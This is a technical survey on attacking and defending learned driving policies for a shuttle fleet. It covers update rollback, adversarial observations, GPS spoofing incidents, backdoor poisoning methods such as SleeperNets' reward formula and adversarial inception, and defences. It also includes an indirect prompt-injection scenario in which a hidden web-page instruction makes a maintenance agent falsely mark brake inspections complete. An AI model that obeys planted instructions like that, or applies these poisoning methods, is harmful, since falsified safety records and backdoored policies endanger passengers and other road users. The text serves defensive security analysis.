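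A rollback attack reinstalls an old version with a known flaw. The supplier signed the old file, so a vehicle that checks only the signature will accept it. For example, if the supplier finds a backdoor in the March shuttle policy and replaces the policy in April, an attacker can restore the backdoor by rolling the fleet back to March, without creating anything new. The baseline design refuses lower version numbers, which forces the attacker to steal keys.

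A freeze attack has a similar effect on a vehicle that never received the April version. The attacker keeps offering the March update as if it were the latest. The small computers in cars often lack reliable clocks, so they may not detect that the information about the update has expired. The attacker needs to control the connection but doesn't need any keys. The attacker can also block update requests altogether, though a supplier may find it more suspicious when a vehicle's requests stop.

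Mixing versions can produce a policy that nobody has approved or tested. Suppose one computer in the shuttle scales the observations and another runs the policy. The March policy uses a maximum gap of 100 metres, and the April policy uses 200. If only the second computer receives the April update, the first still scales a gap of 12 metres to −0.76, which represents 24 metres in the April policy. All gaps look twice as large, as if someone had edited the scaling file, even though both computers hold genuine, signed software.

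Kuppusamy and colleagues describe several ways a vehicle's computers can end up with incompatible software versions. An attacker inside the vehicle's network can, without any keys, block the update to some computers or offer different releases to different computers. An attacker with stolen keys can sign any incompatible combination of new versions. A mismatch can also happen by accident, for example if the power fails halfway through an update.

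### Before and after signing

After the supplier has signed a file, an attacker who wants to change it has to steal the signing keys or find a vehicle that doesn't check signatures. Otherwise, the attacker has to use genuine files in the wrong version or combination.

If the attacker changes the file before signing, the supplier signs the altered version and every vehicle accepts it. A TrojanentRL backdoor is always in place before signing, as is an InfrectroRL backdoor in a public policy that the supplier downloads and builds on. An employee who edits the scaling values an hour before release achieves the same result with much less effort. Kuppusamy and colleagues exclude attacks on a supplier's build and packaging systems from the threats Uptane addresses.

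The company that signs the software may also be unable to inspect it. Carmakers often receive finished software from suppliers without the source code. Kuppusamy and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the carmaker signs this software on the supplier's behalf. The carmaker's signature then proves only that the file hasn't changed since it arrived from the supplier.

An attacker can also alter a policy without changing its stored file. Vyas's thesis describes a third attack, InfRLhammer, which exploits a hardware weakness to flip individual bits of the weights in memory while the policy runs. The stored file still matches its signature, but the shuttle is no longer running the policy in that file. Vyas lists moving this attack from simulation to real hardware as future work.

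## How can an attacker manipulate what a deployed policy observes?

An attacker who never touches the weights, in the file or in memory, can still influence what the shuttle does by choosing what its policy observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this kind of attack a mathematical form. They started from the Markov decision process, the usual model of a reinforcement-learning problem, and added a set B(s), which contains every observation the attacker may substitute when the true state is s. Each step of the resulting state-adversarial Markov decision process runs as follows:

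1. The world is in a true state s.
2. The attacker picks an observation o′ from B(s).
3. The policy chooses an action a on the basis of o′.
4. The world moves from s to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

The last step depends on the true state, which the attacker can influence only through the policy's action. If the true gap is 12 metres, a shuttle that observes a gap of 20 metres still has only 12 metres to stop.

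The possible harm depends heavily on B(s). In the earlier failsafe example, the car should brake at any gap up to 14 metres, and the true gap is 12. An attacker limited to errors of 1 metre can't prevent the braking, but one allowed errors of 8 metres can. The problem can become trivial if the attacker may report anything, so Zhang and colleagues usually limit B(s) to states close to s, such as those within a sensor's normal error, though real attackers don't have to stay within that limit.

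A policy that is optimal under normal conditions can do worse under attack than a random one. In a three-state example from the same paper, the attacker makes the first two states look like each other and the third look like the first. The normally optimal policy then takes the wrong action in every state and earns no reward. A random policy still earns some reward because it ignores its observations.

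Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the damage:

largest loss in value ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × r_max × D

Here r_max is the largest reward, and D is the most that a permitted false observation can shift the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the limit on InfrectroRL's effects, this one is loose. With the same discount factor of 0.99 and no negative rewards, it is informative only when D is below about 0.005. It is more useful as a guide to training, since reducing D reduces the possible damage.

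### Finding the worst false observation

For a fixed policy, finding the most damaging attacker is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker sees the true state and chooses a false observation, which serves as the attacker's action. The policy responds, the world moves on, and the attacker receives the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The probability of reaching s′ after showing the policy o′ in state s is

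p̂(s′ | s, o′) = Σₐ π(a | o′) p(s′ | s, a)

The policy π is treated here as part of the environment. This works only while π stays the same, because p̂ would change if the policy kept learning. An operator who freezes the approved weights to guard against tampering therefore also gives the attacker a fixed policy to attack.

The attacker needs reinforcement learning because the observation that does the most immediate harm may not do the most harm overall. Suppose the shuttle is approaching a van. If the attacker makes the van appear directly ahead, the shuttle brakes sharply and loses 1 point for discomfort. If the attacker keeps the road looking clear instead, the shuttle loses nothing for 20 steps, then hits the van and loses 100 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is equivalent to losing about 82 points now. An attacker who looked only one step ahead would choose to make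 the shuttle brake.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained attackers this way against four simulated robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). The attacker could change each number in the observation by at most 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the robot. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Learned attack |
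|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

The negative returns mean that the attacker made the robot move backwards, not just stop. Random noise of the same size reduced Ant's return by only about 7%, so a supplier who tests a policy with random sensor noise may learn very little about how it would behave under attack. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) had already found that crafted disturbances were about ten times as effective as random ones.

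Part of the weakness lies in the policy's strategy, not in the neural network. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a small grid world where the policy used no network, only a table of the best action for every cell. An attacker could make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly by shifting its observed position by one cell.

The learned attacker doesn't need the policy's weights, but it needs many practice runs against the policy. Someone could get these by buying a shuttle, or perhaps by training a substitute policy. In tests on Atari games, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that disturbances designed for one policy also interfered with others trained on the same task.

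### Choosing the moment

An attacker who can falsify only a few observations gains a lot by choosing the right ones. Suppose an obstacle is present in 5% of the shuttle's steps and the attacker may falsify 5% of all steps. If the attacker picks steps at random, the share that are both falsified and contain an obstacle is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If the attacker falsifies exactly the obstacle steps, then over 10,000 steps it falsifies 500 of them (5% of all steps) instead of 25. That is twenty times as many, although the total number of falsified steps is the same in both cases.

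The factor of twenty probably understates the difference in danger. Suppose each obstacle stays in view for 20 steps, or two seconds at ten decisions per second. Random falsification hides it in one of those steps on average, leaving the policy 19 chances to brake, while a well-timed attack hides it in all 20. But the attacker must know when an obstacle is present. If only half of the falsified steps contain an obstacle, the factor falls from twenty to ten.

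*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker that supplies false observations only when the policy strongly prefers one action over another. In the video game Pong, the policy has little preference while the ball is far from its paddle, so a false observation has no important effect. When the ball is close, one wrong move loses the point. Across five Atari games, this selective attack reduced the score as much as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks. Lin and colleagues also steered policies into states chosen in advance, with a success rate above 70%.

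In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reduced the number of attacks much further. At each step, their attacker predicts where the next few actions would lead with and without interference, and attacks only if the difference is large enough. For a simulated racing car, they measured danger by the car's distance from the centre of the road. One falsified step was enough to attack the car successfully, and two were enough in Pong and Breakout. The attacker needs a good model of both the environment and the policy to make these predictions.

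Critical moments are also rare in driving. At an intersection, for example, the best time to attack is often during the crossing itself, according to Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*. They write the attacker's problem as

maximise the attacker's expected return, subject to Σxₜ ≤ Γ and |δₜ| ≤ ε

where xₜ is 1 if the attacker interferes at step t and 0 otherwise, δₜ is the change to the observation, and Γ is the number of attacks allowed. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) makes a similar point about defence. If developers train a policy under constant attack, it learns to handle a situation that a realistic attacker would have little reason to create.

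An attacker can also disrupt the timing of real data. In *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026), the attacker replaces either the camera image or the speed and route data with a genuine reading from ten steps earlier. Each reading looks normal by itself, but the two no longer describe the same moment. Vehicles typically match readings by timestamp, which won't reveal the mismatch if the attacker falsifies the timestamps too.

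Xiong and Chang tested this in dense simulated town traffic. A policy trained with PPO, a common algorithm, crashed in 6.8% of episodes without an attack. With randomly timed delays, it crashed in 4% of episodes when the delays affected one input at a time and 12% when they affected both. The drop from 6.8% to 4% is probably chance, since it means 10 crashes instead of 17 in 250 episodes. When the attacker had learned which input to delay and when, the policy crashed in 35.6% of episodes. A driving policy built on a vision-language model crashed in 2% of episodes without an attack. Random delays did not raise that rate, but learned delays raised it to 62%.

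The attacker interfered often, though. It could do so in up to 30 of at most 50 steps, and used about 24 on average against the PPO policy. Learned delays were also not always the most effective attack. Against one policy they produced a crash rate of 18.2%, slightly above the 16.8% from an attack that altered the values themselves. Against another they produced 18.6%, well below the 32.2% from altering values.

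### Four routes to the policy's input

In all of these experiments, the attacker can write false data directly into the policy's input. Outside the laboratory, an attacker needs a way to get the data there, and the main methods differ in the access they require.

| Route | What happens | Access to the vehicle | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital change | The data change after the sensor has measured them | Its internal network or computers | Practice against the policy or a substitute |
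| Object or patch | A working sensor records a misleading scene | None, only a place along the route | A design that works in varying light and at different distances and angles |
| Spoofed signal | The sensor measures a signal that the attacker transmits | None, but the transmitter must be in range | Knowledge of the signals the sensor accepts |
| Another agent's behaviour | The policy correctly observes an opponent acting strangely | None, only a presence in the same space | Many practice runs against the policy |

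The digital route gives the attacker the most precise control but requires the deepest access. The vehicle's state may also change before the attacker finishes computing a disturbance for it. Demontis and colleagues describe attempts to solve this by computing in advance a single disturbance that works in many states. Someone with access to a shuttle's internal network might also be able to command the brakes directly, which would be simpler. Experiments with digital changes are therefore better at measuring how fragile a policy is than at predicting what an attacker would do.

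Three of the fourteen attacks on driving in the survey by Demontis and colleagues alter the physical scene. Two paint a pattern on the street and one adds an object. Two of these three make the car leave its lane. Outside driving, the survey describes a robot that could no longer grasp objects when a printed patch was in view. The attacker can't switch a painted pattern on and off, but on a fixed shuttle route, choosing where to paint it largely determines when the shuttle encounters it.

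Many of the surveyed studies run largely in simulators and leave out weather, lighting, sensor noise and calibration errors. If a pattern causes a lane departure in such a study, that is only weak evidence that it would work on wet asphalt at dusk.

### Spoofed satellite signals and other sensors

Satellite navigation provides the best real-world evidence that outsiders can falsify what a machine observes. A receiver calculates its position from how long satellite signals take to arrive. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a local transmitter can drown them out (jamming), which leaves the receiver without a position, or imitate them (spoofing), which gives it a false one.

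In May 2025, screens aboard the container ship MSC Antonia in the Red Sea falsely showed it jumping hundreds of miles south and heading in a new direction. The crew became disoriented and the ship ran aground, according to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*. Salvage took more than five weeks. A later Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships identified 22 spoofing hot spots, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a note from RNTF, a foundation that promotes more resilient navigation systems.

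GPS interference grew during the 2026 war in Iran. On 28 February, it disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships, and some appeared on screens to be at airports or a nuclear power plant (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). By 7 March, the number of affected ships had passed 1,650 (Shukla, 2026, *GPS Jamming Explained*). Both figures come from the shipping intelligence firm Windward and combine jamming with spoofing, so they don't show how many ships received a false position.

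Interference also affects about 900 flights a day, according to a researcher quoted in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026). A false position can set off an urgent warning to pull up when the aircraft is at a safe height. Because several systems rely on satellite signals, one spoofed signal can also disrupt the clocks and the weather radar. Some pilots switch off the terrain alarm, and the head of an international pilots' association fears that crews will stop trusting their safety systems.

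False positions can occur without an attack. On 29 January 2026, ships approaching Los Angeles and Long Beach reported satellite-navigation failures, and one container ship's recorded speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, quote official minutes that name a GPS testing event as the likely cause. A position that drifts by a few metres at a time would be much harder to recognise as false than a speed of 100 knots.

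These incidents confirm that an outsider can falsify positions across a wide area without touching the vehicles. However, none of the reports describes an attack on a learned policy. People were in charge of the ships and aircraft, and the armed forces causing the interference in the Gulf were mainly trying to divert drones and missiles.

The effect of a false satellite position on a controller like the one on Interstate 24 would depend on which parts of the observation use that position. The car's own sensors measure the gap to the vehicle in front, so the gap would stay correct. The target speeds depend on where the car is, so a false position could presumably make the controller follow the targets for a different stretch of road.

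To falsify the gap, an attacker would have to attack the sensor that measures it. Lidar and radar send out laser pulses or radio waves and detect the reflections, so the attacker has to imitate a reflection at the right moment, usually while the vehicle is moving. Delaying a sensor's data may be enough to cause trouble. Xiong and Chang cite an experiment in which a delay of one frame between camera and lidar reduced a standard measure of object detection by 88.5%. The experiment did not test whether the vehicle drove worse.

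### Opponents and false reports

An attacker can also mislead a policy by behaving strangely in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents for simulated humanoid robots in two-player contests. The victims were strong players that had learned by playing against copies of themselves, but the opponents reliably beat them with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. The opponents apparently won by creating situations that the victims' training had not prepared them for, and the victims' networks responded quite differently than they did to a normal opponent. Further training protected a victim from one such opponent, but Gleave and colleagues could then train another that beat it.

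The victim's observations in these contests are accurate. The opponent changes the state itself, which the attacker in a state-adversarial decision process cannot do directly. A robustness certificate that covers small observation errors would therefore offer no protection. It is unclear how well the method would work on roads, where an attacker would have to drive near the shuttle and risk being in the crash.

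Observations are easier to manipulate when vehicles share information. Demontis and colleagues describe an attack on a learned traffic-light controller in which a group of cars reports more vehicles than are present, to shorten its own journeys. The attackers don't need to break into anything, because the controller already accepts reports from passing cars.

### Planted text

Language-model agents, which read text and take actions such as sending messages or changing records, face a similar threat. Their observations include web pages, emails and the results returned by software tools, and outsiders can write some of that text. Suppose the shuttle operator uses such an agent to schedule maintenance, and a supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to mark every brake inspection as complete. The agent may update the records even though its weights and software are still the approved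 ones and the brakes are still uninspected. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. Unlike someone who falsifies a gap reading, the attacker here can plant an order as well as a false fact, and the model receives it in the same input as its operator's instructions. The set B(s) is also hard to define here, because it contains anything an outsider could write on the page, and a small change in wording can completely change the meaning.

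## Where do backdoors belong, since they need access to both sides?

A hidden instruction on a web page works on an unaltered model, but a backdoor needs both an altered policy and a trigger. This is why Vassilev and colleagues claim that only backdoors require control of both training and test data. In principle, an operator could defeat a backdoor by keeping the training clean or by keeping the trigger away from the vehicle, though the second is much harder than it sounds.

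The attacker may also need less access than that description suggests. Vassilev and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor, particularly when a developer outsources the training. InfrectroRL, the weight-editing attack described earlier, uses no training data.

### What the attacker is trying to achieve

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, give the attacker two objectives:

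maximise the average of π⁺(a⁺ | o⁺)

minimise the average of |V(π⁺, o) − V(π, o)|

Here π⁺ is the backdoored policy and π is a clean one. o is an ordinary observation, o⁺ is the same observation with the trigger added, and a⁺ is the action the attacker has chosen. V is a policy's expected return from that point on if no trigger appears.

Suppose the trigger is a yellow sticker and the chosen action is full acceleration. The attacker wants the shuttle to accelerate whenever the sticker is in view, even with a van directly ahead, and otherwise to drive as well as a shuttle without a backdoor.

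A supplier's acceptance test normally measures V, which the attacker tries to leave unchanged. A thousand extra test drives would measure V more precisely, but they couldn't show the sticker's effect unless a sticker happened to be on the route. The training run also looks normal, because the learner's average return rises much as it would without the attack.

### Fixed rewards and why they can fail

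Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) showed in *TrojDRL* that an attacker with access to training could plant a backdoor by poisoning as little as 0.025% of the training data. The resulting policies performed almost as well as clean ones until the trigger appeared. The method adds the trigger to a few observations, then gives the learner a reward of +1 if it takes the attacker's chosen action and −1 otherwise.

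A later attack, BadRL, poisons only the states in which the chosen action would do the most harm. Rathbun and colleagues point out that finding those states requires full access to the training environment, which an attacker is unlikely to have if the supplier's simulator is proprietary.

Fixed rewards don't always work because the learner also counts what happens afterwards. Suppose the shuttle earns 1 for every safe decision after it brakes for the van, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Those later rewards are worth γ/(1 − γ) = 99. If it accelerates, the trip ends and it earns nothing more. When the attacker adds the sticker and pays +c for accelerating and −c for braking, the two actions are worth

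accelerate: c

brake: 99 − c

Accelerating is better only if c is more than 49.5, so a reward of 1 has no effect. But the learner collects c each time it meets the trigger and obeys, so if c is raised, it may start taking longer routes to meet the trigger more often, which makes its ordinary driving worse. Rathbun and colleagues proved that in some tasks fixed rewards fail at one objective or the other, however large c is and however many observations the attacker poisons.

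Their own attack, SleeperNets, adjusts the false reward to the situation:

false reward = (1 for the chosen action, 0 for any other) − γV(next state)

When the learner computes an action's value, it adds γV(next state) back, and the two terms cancel. In the example, braking earns a false reward of −99 and leads to a future worth 99, for a total of 0, while accelerating totals 1. The attacker also corrects the reward one step before the trigger so that the false rewards don't spread to ordinary driving.

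Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy under these rewards always takes the chosen action when the trigger is present and is also a best policy for the original task when the trigger is absent. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows V exactly. In practice, the attacker estimates V from the recorded rewards after an episode ends. The proof also covers only the best policy, which training may not find.

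The attack still worked well in experiments on six simulated tasks, including driving, stock trading and video games. When the trigger was present, the backdoored policies took the chosen action 100% of the time, and they kept at least 96.5% of the normal return. In Breakout, the attacker could reduce the poisoning to 0.001% of training steps. By comparison, TrojDRL succeeded 57% of the time in a highway-merging task, and in a car-racing task it left the policy with only 27% of its normal return, which any supplier would notice. However, Rathbun and colleagues tested TrojDRL without its option of controlling the learner's actions, and BadRL with a handmade trigger instead of an optimised one, so the full versions might have done better.

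### Backdoors within the normal range of rewards

A reward of −99 is easy to spot in a task where rewards run from 0 to 1. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) make this criticism of their own earlier method, SleeperNets, in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. In the game Q*bert, which has the same reward range, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced false rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A range check would catch these without false alarms.

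Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which can disable the attack without anyone noticing. If the program clips the shuttle's rewards to between 0 and 1, accelerating at the sticker is worth at most 1, while braking is worth 99. Forcing the learner to accelerate more often during training doesn't help the attacker, because it doesn't change what accelerating is worth.

Adversarial inception gets around this by changing the recorded actions. After an episode, the attacker finds a step where the learner did well, such as braking behind the van, adds the sticker to the stored observation, and changes the stored action from braking to accelerating. The record now shows that accelerating at the sticker led to a safe and profitable trip, and every reward is within the normal range. Rathbun and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 100% of the time in several environments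 with bounded rewards and had little effect on normal performance.

A range check is worth having but would not stop this attack. The simulator never executed the edited actions, so a supplier who keeps a separate log of executed actions could in principle find the mismatch.

The trigger doesn't have to be visible. *TooBadRL* (2025) describes an attack that optimises which numbers in the observation to alter, what values to give them and when to insert them during training. The attack succeeded 97% to nearly 100% of the time on four control tasks trained with PPO. For a controller that observes speeds and gaps, the trigger might be a particular combination of speed and gap values.

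### A test on a real robot

In most of these experiments, the attacker can write the trigger directly into the policy's input. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic case with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates around obstacles using a camera and lidar. The attacker could place a printed patch on the floor, where the camera would see it, but could not alter the lidar readings.

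A fixed trigger is less reliable when the policy also uses lidar, because the same patch appears alongside different readings each time. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the policy on many variations of the patch, which they generated with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) and then altered in size, brightness and angle. They poisoned the 5% of training steps that had the most influence on learning. They trained the policy in a simulator and tested it on the physical robot.

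The table compares their results with those of the earlier attacks in Rathbun and colleagues' highway simulation. TRPO, like PPO, is a training algorithm.

| Attack | Simulated highway merging (PPO) | Real robot (PPO) | Real robot (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 57.2% | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 0.2% | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 100% | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| Varied patches | not tested | 83.5% | 76.3% |

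The simulation figures give the probability of the chosen action when the trigger is present, while the robot figures give the share of trials in which the robot carried out the chosen behaviour. Even so, SleeperNets' fall from best attack in the simulation to worst on the robot is striking. The comparison may be unfair, since SleeperNets works by altering rewards, which Huang and colleagues' stated rules do not allow.

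Without the patch, the PPO robot with the varied-patch backdoor reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. When Huang and colleagues used a single fixed patch instead, the attack's success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. Poisoning 15% of the steps raised the success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of trials without the patch, a drop that a supplier would be more likely to notice.

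Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only a small part of the training data. But their training procedure also includes a separate update that pushes the weights directly towards the chosen behaviour, which seems to require control of the training code. The 83.5% figure is therefore better evidence of what an insider or a malicious supplier could do than of what a data contributor could.

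In one demonstration, a robot drove into an obstacle even though its lidar readings were untouched. Comparing the camera with the lidar would not have exposed the attack, because both sensors were working correctly and there really was a patch on the floor.

### Is it enough to block the trigger?

An operator can make some triggers much harder to deliver. If the attacker has to insert the trigger into the data between the camera and the policy, securing that connection will stop the attack. It is harder to prevent someone from putting a sticker on a lamp post, and some triggers are ordinary events.

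*BAFFLE* (2022) lists several examples of backdoors from earlier research. In one, the attacker drives a car near a learned traffic controller and activates the backdoor by accelerating or braking. In others, the trigger is a series of legal moves by an opponent in a game, or a pattern spread over several observations. Nobody falsifies the observations in these cases, so checking whether they are true won't reveal the trigger.

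The attacker may not need to be there at all. Suppose the trigger is an unusual pattern of braking by the vehicle in front, and it occurs by chance on one trip in 10,000. The probability that 1,000 test trips all miss it is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

A fleet of 100 shuttles that each make 20 trips a day would then meet the trigger about once every five days, so the attacker would only have to wait at runtime.

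The attacker gives up control over when and where the shuttle misbehaves. The trigger also has to be fairly rare. If it occurred on one trip in 100, the supplier would expect to meet it about ten times in 1,000 test trips. This is consistent with Rathbun and colleagues' observation that SleeperNets still works with naturally occurring triggers if they are rare enough during normal training.

The operator also doesn't know what to block. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) demonstrates this with Breakout, a game in which the player knocks tiles out of a wall. The trigger was a missing tile that looked like an ordinary part of the game, although the rules made that particular gap practically impossible.

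### Defences against unknown triggers

Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. Every defence therefore has to assume something about the trigger or its effects. The table lists what five defences need, based mainly on a comparison in *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026).

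| Defence | Needs the weights? | Needs clean observations? | Retrains the policy? | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | No | Yes | No | The trigger lies outside normal variation |
| BIRD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Retraining can remove the neurons that respond to the trigger |
| SHINE | Yes | No | Yes | The defender can reconstruct the trigger |
| Activation monitoring | Yes | Yes | No | The trigger causes unusual activity inside the network |
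| Plan2Cleanse | No | No, but needs a simulator | No | The trigger causes a visible loss of performance |

Bharti and colleagues proposed the projection defence in 2022. The defender collects clean observations, works out the directions in which they normally vary, and removes everything else from each new observation. Suppose a shuttle has two sensors that always report the same gap in clean data. If a trigger makes them report 20 and 12 metres, the projection changes both to 16, the nearest pair of equal values. But if the trigger is a true gap of 12 metres at a certain speed, both sensors agree and the projection leaves the readings unchanged.

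Vyas and colleagues found the same weakness in Breakout. Projection removed a white square in the corner of the screen but not the missing tile, and changing the number of directions it kept made no substantial difference. The method also took several days to run, longer than training the policy.

Neither BIRD nor SHINE stopped InfrectroRL in the tests described earlier. The evidence for SHINE is also mixed, since Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published results, even with the official code and help from its first author.

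Chen and colleagues compared other defences in Breakout, using a simple patch as the trigger. The backdoored policy scored 22.9 without the patch and 16.3 with it. Projection raised the score with the patch to 21.5, Plan2Cleanse to 20.5 and BIRD to 19.9. Projection and BIRD scored the same without the patch as with it, so they reduced the policy's normal performance. Neural Cleanse, a defence designed for image classifiers, lowered the scores to 6.5 with the patch and 8.2 without it.

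**Activation monitoring.** Vyas and colleagues looked for signs of the trigger inside the network. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded in clean episodes, then raised an alarm if too many neurons' responses fell outside their usual range. They tested this in a small grid world where the agent has to avoid lava and the trigger is a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares. The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones. In a car, an alarm could hand control to a human operator.

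This was the best of 720 combinations of settings, and a defender who has never seen the trigger would not know which to choose. False alarms are also a problem when triggers are rare. If the same rates applied to the shuttles, 10,000 trips would produce about 300 false alarms and one real trigger. That would mean handing over control about 60 times a day across the fleet. The alarm would also have to sound before the shuttle acted, and the published rates don't show whether it would, because they are for whole episodes.

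Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues, searches for triggers by trial and error in a simulator. An artificial opponent tries different sequences of actions, and the search concentrates on those that reduce the policy's return the most. In one contest between simulated humanoid robots, the search found a trigger in 99.7% of runs, compared with 60.9% for an earlier method, PolicyCleanse. In a simulated wireless network, the rate was 94% when the backdoor responded readily to its trigger and 74% when it rarely responded. The search found no triggers in clean policies.

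Once the search has found a trigger, the system watches for similar behaviour at runtime and replaces the policy's action with the best alternative it can find in a short simulation. In the humanoid contest, this raised the policy's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. With four-legged robots, the win rate was only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse. The humanoid version simulates 2,000 steps for every action it replaces, which a shuttle making ten decisions per second would have to finish within a tenth of a second.

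Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. It can also find only what the simulator can represent, so a search over the movements of other vehicles will never discover a yellow sticker. Still, the method has an advantage for a shuttle supplier, because any braking pattern it finds that reliably makes the shuttle crash needs fixing, whether or not anyone planted it.

### Who should be responsible for backdoors?

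Whoever trains the policy and approves its updates has to bear the main responsibility for backdoors. The harmful behaviour is in the policy, so replacing the policy with a clean one removes the danger from every trigger, while a runtime defence has to recognise a trigger that only the attacker knows. The party that trains the policy is also more likely to have the training data, code and simulator needed to investigate. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolated training systems, which are harder for an attacker to reach.

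Runtime controls can still limit the harm. The Interstate 24 failsafe would override a backdoored policy just as it would any other poisoned one, without having to recognise the trigger. But it can only add braking, so it would not prevent a sudden stop in front of a lorry. A full stop was one of the behaviours Huang and colleagues planted in their robot.

The operator's logs can also help the supplier find the cause. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack detected in operation back to the malicious training samples. This requires the operator to have kept the observations from just before the shuttle misbehaved, which may be the only record of the trigger apart from the attacker's own.

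## Which controls protect training and policy updates?

Poison forensics can trace malicious samples only after a shuttle has misbehaved. The supplier has many earlier chances to stop a bad policy, from recording the first drive to installing the update on the last vehicle. The table lists the main controls in order.

| Control | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated training | Outsiders who alter rewards or experience during the run | Insiders, and anything harmful the supplier brings in |
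| Controlled data and simulators | Later edits to recordings and simulator settings | Drives that were misleading from the start |
| Pinned dependencies | Swapped or look-alike libraries | Libraries whose official release is malicious |
| Provenance records | Unapproved data or code, if someone checks | Poison in approved data |
| Independent rebuilding | Tampering on the training servers | Data and libraries that both builds share |
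| Acceptance tests | Sabotage and obvious faults | Backdoors, rare faults and mild ones |
| Signing | Changes after signing | Changes before signing |
| Protected delivery | Old, mixed or withheld versions | Faults in the current version |
| Installation checks | Files that differ from the approved ones | Changes in memory after loading |
| Staged release | A fault that reaches the whole fleet at once | Faults that don't appear during the trial |
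| Rollback or retraining | Continued use of a policy known to be bad | Poison that nobody has noticed |

### Keeping the training run clean

Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating the training system, which would cut off the live connection that Xu and colleagues' reward attack needs. Isolation can't be complete, though, because the recordings, simulator and software libraries have to come from outside the system.

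Recordings are easier to protect after a drive than during it. When a drive ends, the shuttle can compute a cryptographic hash of the recording, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single digit of the file. If the supplier stores the hashes separately, it can detect later edits. But hashes can't expose a misleading drive that a contributor staged, because the unedited recording would match its hash. Statistical screening might catch some of these drives, though Qiu and colleagues conclude from their own attack that defenders need more than simple outlier detection.

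The supplier can protect simulator settings in the same way and also check them against real shuttles. If a real shuttle stops in 17 metres and the simulated one needs 25 from the same speed, someone may have changed the simulator's settings for the brakes or tyre grip. This check works only for quantities that someone measures.

Developers pin a dependency by recording the exact version and hash of a library and refusing anything else. That should have blocked the fake PyTorch package described earlier, which had the right name but the wrong contents. It would not have blocked the XZ Utils backdoor, because the official release contained it and a careful developer would have pinned that release. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone updates the pinned version and hash.

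A provenance record links all these inputs to the finished policy. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a simple record in which a named party attests that it made model X by following process P with inputs I. For the shuttle, P would be the training code and settings, and I would be the recordings, simulator and libraries, each with its hash. The shuttle operator could then refuse any policy trained on data from an unapproved source.

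A poisoned recording from an approved source would look like any other entry in the list. The party that signs the record could also lie. Under CoSAI's approach, users stop trusting anyone who has made a false claim, but only after someone discovers it.

### Training that tolerates some poison

If the supplier can't keep out every bad recording, it can train in such a way that a few of them make no difference. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, do this for offline reinforcement learning by making several policies vote:

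1. A hash of each recorded drive assigns the drive to one of 50 groups. The assignment depends only on that drive, so changing one drive never moves another.
2. The supplier trains a separate policy on each group.
3. In operation, all 50 policies choose an action, and the shuttle takes the most popular one.

Suppose 35 policies vote to brake behind the van and 15 vote to coast. An attacker who adds or removes one drive affects one group, and so can change at most one vote. After k such changes, the worst possible result is

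35 − k votes to brake, 15 + k votes to coast

Braking still wins by 26 to 24 after nine changes. A tenth would produce a tie, which COPA breaks by a fixed rule that might favour either action. Replacing a drive counts as two changes, because the old drive leaves one group and the new one may join another. The majority therefore survives only four replacements.

This is a robustness certificate for training data. It holds no matter how the attacker designs the poisoned drives, and it applies separately to each observation, including one that contains a trigger. Since the shuttle counts the votes at every decision, it could also treat a narrow majority as a warning.

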